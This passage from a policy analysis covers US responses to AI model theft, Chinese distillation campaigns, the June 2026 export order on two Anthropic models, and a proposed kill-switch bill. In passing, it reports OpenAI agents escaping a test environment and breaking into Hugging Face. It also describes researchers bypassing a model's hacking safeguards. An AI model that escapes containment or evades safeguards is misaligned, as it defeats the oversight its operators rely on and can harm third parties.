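These polls are weak evidence about politics. The participants attend workshops on AI security and may well think theft more likely than other people do, and knowing about computer security does not help them predict how a president will behave. The 32.8 per cent figure also combines two questions, whether the government would try and whether it would succeed in time. None of the published questions was about a takeover. The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* presumably covered one at times, but *AI 2027* does not report how often a theft occurred in them or how the players responded.

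One result bears on whether a takeover would help. The ten participants estimated a 51 per cent chance that at least one of 200 top researchers in a US government project would be a foreign spy or coerced, even if the project had selected its staff to avoid this. The figure for a Chinese project was 31.7 per cent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also treats theft as a continuing danger. It recommends a geopolitics division with detailed plans for several emergencies, including theft of the project's own weights.

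### An illustrative calculation

The five conditions for a takeover can be combined into a single estimate. The figures below are invented for illustration, and each assumes the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition | Chance | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| The theft succeeds | 0.30 | 30% |
| Someone notices it | 0.60 | 18% |
| Investigators attribute it to a state | 0.80 | 14.4% |
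| The government treats it as an emergency | 0.50 | 7.2% |
| The government responds by taking over the lab | 0.15 | 1.1% |

With these numbers, the chance that a theft occurs and leads to a takeover is about 1 per cent. The last of the numbers is the most disputed. A reader who finds Aschenbrenner's argument persuasive might put it at 0.6, which raises the result to about 4 per cent. Better detection has a smaller effect. If officials noticed and correctly attributed every successful theft, the result would rise from about 1 per cent to only 2.25 per cent.

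Once a president learns that China has stolen a model, the first three conditions have been met. The chance of a takeover is then 0.5 × 0.15, or 7.5 per cent. With the higher final figure, it is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. Someone can therefore consistently believe that theft is very unlikely to cause a takeover in the coming years and that a takeover would be a serious possibility immediately after a theft. Forecasters who disagree may be answering different questions. In *AI 2027* the first four conditions hold, so the outcome depends on the fifth, which fails.

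The figures would probably change together. A model that could do AI research on its own would be more tempting to steal, more alarming to lose and easier to present as a government matter. If the chance of a successful theft rose to 0.6, the chance of an emergency to 0.9 and the chance of a takeover to 0.6, with the other two figures unchanged, the combined chance would be about 16 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out thefts that nobody notices. With the original figures, the chance that a theft succeeds and stays hidden is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent, nearly as high as the 14.4 per cent for a theft that officials notice and attribute. As in the 2026 scenario, a hidden theft could still put a rival ahead, and that lead could alarm the government into taking control.

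## Distillation accusations against Chinese firms, January 2025 to September 2026

From January 2025, American labs publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training models on the outputs of stronger ones. This was a smaller loss than the theft of a finished model, which forecasters were imagining at the time. By September 2026, three US security agencies had backed the complaint and named six Chinese companies. The US government therefore had to decide how to respond to copying that the labs wanted it to stop.

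### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that R1 appeared to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million, while American labs were spending far more. That figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the general model from which it built R1, and left out earlier research and experiments. Technology shares fell after the release, which commentators called a "Sputnik moment".

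OpenAI soon told reporters that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In 2024 security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had noticed people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software query a model. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

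Neither the companies nor Sacks published the evidence, so outsiders could not judge how much DeepSeek had taken or how it had used the data. There was also a technical reason for doubt, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek could have collected o1's answers, but it could not simply have copied the long chains of reasoning that made R1 impressive.

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on R1. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs. It said V3 was trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have acquired some of those models' knowledge indirectly. This is plausible, since people had been posting such answers online for two years, but it does not explain the traffic that Microsoft saw.

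### What governments did about R1

Within weeks, Australia, Taiwan, Texas and the US Navy told officials not to use DeepSeek, mainly because they feared that data users typed into it, which DeepSeek stores in China, would not be secure. They would have had the same concern even if DeepSeek had built R1 without help from American models.

Chip policy responded more to R1's success than to its suspected origins. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It relented that summer. In December, less than a year after R1's release, it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

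The accusation that DeepSeek had copied American models suited people who wanted to keep the controls on chip exports. The controls looked futile if DeepSeek had caught up through clever engineering alone, but they might still be working if it had relied on copying. The accusation did not stop the administration from loosening them.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models. The committee also accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers and using restricted chips, and it mainly recommended tighter export controls. No binding measure of 2025 seems to have depended on the distillation charge.

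### The labs publish figures

The accusations became much more specific in February 2026. On 12 February OpenAI sent the House committee a memo about what it called "distillation attacks". Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to the committee in April, quoted OpenAI's claim that Chinese companies used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American capabilities. OpenAI said DeepSeek's employees had written code to query American models automatically and disguised their traffic by sending it through other companies. Defense One (2026) quoted OpenAI calling the attempts "ongoing". Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

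Anthropic published the most detailed figures on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censored replies to political questions | Account data led to particular researchers |
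| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Account data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Account data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to American models. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

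The figures work out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a single account reveals little. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt aimed at the same narrow skill. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared the task to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", O'Brien reports.

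Two details make Anthropic's account more convincing. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its launch. Anthropic also found DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This method can produce training material even when a lab hides its model's original reasoning, which weakens the technical doubt about R1. Anthropic did not show that DeepSeek had used the method on o1.

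Politicians mentioned DeepSeek more than any other company, but it accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges, while MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths. Even 150,000 exchanges could be useful, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. But that many replies from Claude could hardly explain most of what DeepSeek's best models can do.

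This was much better evidence than anyone had offered in 2025, but it came from the accuser, Anthropic, which published totals and described its methods without releasing the underlying records. Anthropic traced the campaigns to companies and did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered them.

### The Model Theft Act and NSTM-4

Congress and the White House took up the complaint in April. On 15 April Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

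Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how the bill would work. Within 180 days of its passage, the executive branch would have to determine which foreign companies had extracted capabilities from American models, who had supplied their fraudulent accounts, and whether foreign governments had given them material help. It would publish the names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of officials would then vote on whether to put each company on the Entity List. The president could also freeze a company's American property under a 1977 law on economic emergencies.

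The president would not have to impose those sanctions. An article in Just Security defends this discretion because a president who can postpone a penalty can offer to drop it if the copying stops. The president could also do nothing, and the article concedes that past American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property give sceptics good reason to expect that.

The bill would let American labs voluntarily report attacks through a confidential channel, and the government would publish advice on how to detect attacks. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provided the money.

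On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of distilling American models on an industrial scale, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists the government's four commitments. It would:

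- tell American AI companies who was copying their models and how
- help the companies coordinate their defences
- develop best practices with them
- explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

Only the last commitment suggested punishment, and it did not bind the government to any particular penalty. Kratsios also qualified the accusation. Asia Times quotes him as saying that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although he said they could perform comparably on selected tests at much lower cost.

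Diplomacy may explain some of the restraint. Kratsios named no Chinese company, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* noted that Trump was about to visit Beijing to seek economic concessions. Chan doubted that Trump would want to upset Xi Jinping before the trip. But the day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

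The House China committee wanted a harsher response. Its report that spring called on Congress to have the Commerce Department treat model extraction as industrial espionage, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The committee also wanted to refer cases to prosecutors.

Loosening antitrust restrictions would be some of the most useful help the government could give the labs against Chinese distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently begun exchanging information about distillation, but their lawyers worried that this might violate antitrust law. Just Security recommends that the antitrust authorities declare narrow exchanges acceptable, as they did for information about cyberattacks in 2014.

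### Summer warnings and the September advisory

In June, Anthropic brought Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, into the dispute. It alleged in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had sent Claude 28.8 million queries, far more than the combined total in its February report.

That month Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI. It told the defense secretary and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to work with companies on security protocols to keep advanced models from being stolen or copied, Government Executive (2026) reported. A more forceful provision bars companies from disabling or altering, without government approval, an AI system on which American forces depend, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. That provision restricts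 labs that sell to the armed forces, but it addresses the military's reliance on its suppliers, which would be a concern even if China copied nothing.

In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the United States might impose sanctions over distillation. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published the government's most detailed statement, a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

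The agencies made two claims that went beyond the labs' February disclosures. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it, and they judged that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Knowing about a campaign does not mean directing it. Beijing almost certainly knew of the accusations by September, but even if officials tolerated the companies' methods, that would not mean the companies were acting for the state.

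The advisory's dates raise doubts about the first claim. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5, one of the 12, in August 2025, about seven months after R1 appeared, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out even later. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but data from GPT-5 cannot explain why the original R1 was so good.

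The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used. OpenAI publishes that model's weights and lets others build on it, so distilling it would not obviously wrong anyone. These problems do not refute the main accusation, which is consistent with what several labs reported, but they suggest that the agencies' evidence varies in quality. A list of models and skills is also not enough to show that distillation was the core of anyone's strategy.

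The agencies advised the labs to verify customers' identities more carefully, share information, and watch for accounts that never go idle. They also recommended that the labs subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a lab could switch a suspect to a weaker model without saying so. This might spoil the copied data, but a customer whom the lab had wrongly flagged would get worse answers without knowing why.

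Nick Andersen, acting head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, "strongly urge[d]" AI companies to protect themselves immediately but did not order them to.

### Whether distillation is theft

China rejected the April accusations. Its embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and objected to the "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokesman said the United States was smearing the achievements of China's AI industry. These statements did not explain the accounts or traffic that Anthropic had described.

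Other critics point out that distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method". A Chinese company that distils Claude breaks Anthropic's terms, but that is usually a matter for contract law. Anthropic still has its model afterwards, and someone has often paid for the answers. OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the outputs but forbid using them to build competing models.

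The legal case for calling distillation theft is uncertain. Just Security calls it a novel question whether a lab's outputs can be trade secrets once customers have seen them. A charge of unauthorized computer access might fit better, because the distillers used false credentials to get around restrictions. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to criminalize intentional distillation that breaches a model's terms of service.

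The definition affects which measures the government can use against a distiller. The law that the State Department used in October 2026 against associates of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding applies to theft of trade secrets, so it is hard to use against a distiller if a model's outputs are not trade secrets. Commerce can add a company to the Entity List without showing trade secret theft. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American national security or foreign policy.

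Many people also found the labs hypocritical. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. One Reddit user wrote, "How the turn tables," quoting *The Office*. The comparison is fair up to a point, since AI companies on both sides have built models from work whose owners had not agreed to it. But it weakens the labs' moral position more than their security argument, because a foreign military could benefit from a copied model however the original developer had behaved.

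O'Brien also draws a comparison with Anysphere, an American company that acknowledged basing a version of its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, so Anysphere did not need false accounts to get it.

The labs reply that they object to fraud and its consequences, not to distillation itself. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons or attack computers, and that a foreign lab could pass the model's abilities to an army or a security service. The second concern has some support, since the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, has documented dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The first concern is a good reason to worry about any powerful model without safeguards, including one that a Chinese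 company built entirely by itself, so it does not show that copying is the main problem.

The labs also have a large commercial interest in the outcome. Chinese companies offer similar models at lower prices or for free, and The Straits Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google feared that copies could take their customers. Sanctions for distillation would weaken these rivals. Anthropic also supports controls on chip exports, and argued in its February report that distillation had made those controls look less effective than they were. It added that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and that this strengthens the case for restricting them.

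Several American companies reported similar campaigns, and Anthropic said that others had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Their evidence may be accurate, but they all compete with the accused companies, and the government probably relied heavily on their records. An independent body with access to those records could test how much the copied outputs contributed to the accused companies' models, which remains the weakest part of the accusation.

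### Why no penalty followed

The Model Theft Act had not become law by early December 2026. Its best chance of passing was as part of the defence bill that Congress passes every year, to which lawmakers also proposed a separate amendment on distillation. The House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Senate was slower, and a vote to move ahead with its version failed on 14 July, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*.

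In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass the Model Theft Act and put the accused labs on the Entity List. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment in the final defence package. The Model Theft Act was not among them. Another proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act of 22 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reported that the House had sent it to a committee.

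There is no public sign that the United States penalized any Chinese lab specifically for distillation during this period. At least three of the six accused companies faced restrictions for other reasons. Texas and the US Navy restricted DeepSeek over data security. The Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies. The Commerce Department added Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) to the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's armed forces. The November 2026 additions to the Entity List concerned chip diversion.

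Z.AI's case suggests that the Entity List would not stop distillation by itself. The agencies say the company had copied billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, well over a year after Commerce listed it. A listing makes it harder to buy American chips, but a distiller mainly needs accounts, which it can buy from intermediaries. Listed companies have also avoided restrictions by setting up new subsidiaries within weeks. The US government suspended a rule that automatically extended restrictions to subsidiaries until November 2026, as part of a trade truce with China.

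Just Security proposes increasing the pressure in stages. The Commerce Department would list DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax first. If they continued distilling American models, the president would cut them off from American cloud computing and sanction the individuals and proxy services involved. Full sanctions on the companies would come last. Each step has drawbacks for the United States. China could restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has before, and American firms that use Chinese models might have to replace them.

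None of the responses to distillation goes beyond voluntary help to labs, the second degree on the scale of state control. Some are only warnings, proposals or threats.

| Date | Measure | Degree | New duty for US labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Bans on DeepSeek on official devices | 1 | None |
| April 2025 | Licence for H20 sales to China | 1 | None; it bound chip exporters |
| April 2026 | Model Theft Act, approved in committee | 1 and 2 | None; reporting would be voluntary |
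| April 2026 | NSTM-4 | 2, with penalties to explore | None |
| April 2026 | Diplomatic warnings about three companies | Short of 1 | None |
| June 2026 | Memorandum 11, provisions on copying | 2 | None; officials must work with labs |
| July 2026 | Bessent's warning | 1, as a threat | None |
| September 2026 | Advisory by three agencies | 2 | None; recommendations only |
| October 2026 | AI Cyber Defense Act, in committee | 2 | None; standards would be voluntary |

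Congress could require companies that sell access to powerful models to verify their customers' identities, as banks must, without the government taking over any of them. Such a rule would directly address the fraudulent accounts, but it would also mean more paperwork and less privacy for legitimate users. The agencies left identity checks to the labs' discretion.

Officials treated the labs as injured companies that deserved help, much as they had treated the chipmaker Micron. They could have blamed the labs, as Congress blamed the satellite makers in 1998, because the labs were selling the access used for the copying. But the labs had reported the problem themselves and already had a financial reason to stop it.

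The mild response to distillation is limited evidence of how Washington would react to stolen weights. The distillers did not take a complete model, and the US government accused Beijing of knowing about the campaigns but did not claim that Beijing had ordered them. Kratsios himself said the copies were weaker than the originals, which made it harder to call the loss an emergency.

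## June 2026: an emergency federal order over two models

The government let the labs decide how to resist distillation, but in June 2026, for a different reason, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company withdrew both from all its customers for more than two weeks. Nobody had stolen either model, but this is the closest case so far to emergency federal control of a frontier lab, and officials could use some of the same powers after a theft.

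### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

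At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

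Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad.

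The letter relied on two existing powers. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

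His stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself, according to S&P Global (2026).

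Lutnick's fear resembled the fear of theft, since in both cases a foreign state would gain the use of an exceptional hacking tool. But a spy who bypasses the safeguards is still using a model on Anthropic's computers, so the company can switch it off, as it could not with a stolen copy.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass that turned up minor flaws, and it did not think this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process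 for doing so.

Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, blocking this technique did not keep the ability from Chinese intelligence, which could use Kimi instead. Officials may have worried more about later bypasses. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" one, which unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. Fable 5's safeguards were built around the same model as Mythos 5, so a universal bypass could give users many of Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

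Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical details to check it against. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named the same centre when lawmakers asked who assesses such risks. If Anthropic described the centre's view accurately, it is hard to see why the original safeguards warranted an emergency order.

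Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, described the government's record for those measures as "slim". Some observers suspected that the June order was part of the same dispute. Nobody has shown that it was, but the government might have dealt more quietly with a lab it trusted.

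### Is using a model an export?

The main legal doubt is whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it. Under the export rules, revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's prompt does not clearly reveal controlled technology, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or code.

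The department could reply that access makes distillation possible, and the labs' own complaints about Chinese companies might support this argument. The essay in Harvard Law Review argues that the reply is weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version, with a lot of effort, but the rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export of this kind.

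Past practice also counts against the department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power now. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more favorable to the government, calling its legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky".

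On 18 June four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler said in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the kind of letter the department had issued did not need one.

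No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore try the same method again with no existing ruling against it.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also worked with officials on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, by the company's count, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests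 than before.

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, ending the order after 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Anthropic made four commitments as part of the settlement. It would:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release
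- report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic's managers kept control of its research, and the government took no shares or board seats. The order belongs at the fourth degree of state control, but its formal effect was temporary. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a "fragile truce".

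The threat of another order remained. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the president's voluntary process for new releases. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. A lab can refuse such a request, but after June it would have to consider how Lutnick might respond.

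### What officials could do after a theft

Lutnick needed no new law or court order, and Anthropic complied within hours. Congress took at least six months to pass new controls after the public learned of the spy scandals of the 1940s and 1990s. A president who learned that a foreign state had stolen a model could give the lab its first orders without waiting for Congress.

The inclusion of Anthropic's foreign staff matters even more after a theft. Officials who suspected an insider could use a similar letter to bar foreign employees from the weights immediately. Their legal basis would be clearer than in June, since direct access to the weights is probably an export of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. They would still have to write to each company separately, because the January 2025 export rule that would have put weights on the general control list was never enforced.

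Such an order could badly hurt the lab without stopping the spy. The June order did not cover citizens or lawful residents. Many of the labs' foreign-born researchers may belong to those groups, but losing the rest would slow the lab's work, and a spy with an American passport could carry on as before.

A licence rule also has no effect on a stolen copy, because it restricts whom a lab may serve, and a foreign intelligence service that has the weights doesn't need the lab's service. Switching off the original for everyone could make matters worse. The organizations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software lost access to it on 12 June. If China had held a stolen copy, its hackers would still have had the model after American defenders lost it. After the theft of a model that is good at hacking, the government might do better to give more defenders access to it.

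An order issued after a theft would also be harder to end. Anthropic could offer the government a new classifier within two weeks, but a lab cannot repair its security that quickly. Harris and Harris's expert estimates that even SL4 would take at least 18 months. Officials would have to lift the order while the lab was still vulnerable or keep it in force for much longer than 18 days. If they kept it in force, they might begin to decide which projects were safe enough to continue, which would move them towards a takeover.

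### Voluntary help with protecting weights

The administration was far less forceful about theft from the labs. The White House set out its general policy in July 2025 in *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* quotes a passage on helping companies protect their inventions from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation were to work with leading developers on this. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* describes the plan's policy goals for federal agencies as nonbinding, and the passage on theft created no duty for a lab.

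Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a commitment in its opening statement of policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but most of the order concerns the hacking abilities of new models. Agencies must improve the security of their own computers, and the National Security Agency must decide which models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

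The order sets deadlines for agencies, but participation is voluntary for companies. Its most specific protection against theft requires the government to meet cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements when it accesses a lab's model. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which is a different crime from breaking into an AI company.

One clause of the executive order says that nothing in its section on new models authorizes a mandatory licensing system. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on two new models. This did not formally contradict the clause, because he relied on export law, not the order. But a company that read the order as a promise that it could release models without permission would have been mistaken.

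The memorandum of 5 June offers the most practical help against theft. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the heads of the defence, energy and intelligence departments had 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships could include:

- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which friendly attackers test a system
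- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and digital protection for data centres.

Aschenbrenner expected a government project to bring several of these, including intensive vetting, but under the memorandum a lab could get such help and stay independent. Labs could also decline, and those with the weakest security may be the least eager to have officials examine it, so a voluntary scheme could miss the companies that need it most.

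The memorandum binds agencies directly and companies only through their government contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, such as the rule that no supplier may disable a system American forces depend on. A lab therefore has little reason to comply unless it has or wants government contracts. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may go further.

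The memorandum also requires officials to plan high-security advanced AI computing centres for the government's own use, if Congress provides the money. It does not propose moving a private lab into them, but if they existed when a theft came to light, a president who wanted to take over the lab would have somewhere safer to put its next model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the government shut down a dangerous model. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, gives the Hugging Face incident and the Commerce Department's "awkward" reliance on export law in June as the reasons for the bill.

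The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that sell access to an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running, and shut it down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. These rules would be binding on every large developer, which puts them at the third degree of state control.

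The bill's emergency power belongs at the fourth degree. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict a model or switch it off, and fine the company up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't respond within five days, that would count as a refusal, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Anthropic had no such timetable for seeking review in June.

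The emergency power applies when a model resists being shut down, hides its actions from monitors, escapes human control, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Because the bill excludes structured testing, lawyers could argue over whether it covers either of the incidents that prompted it. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5, and OpenAI's agents started inside a test and then left it. The bill clearly does not cover ordinary theft, so the secretary could not use the power if a Chinese spy copied the weights of a model that was behaving properly.

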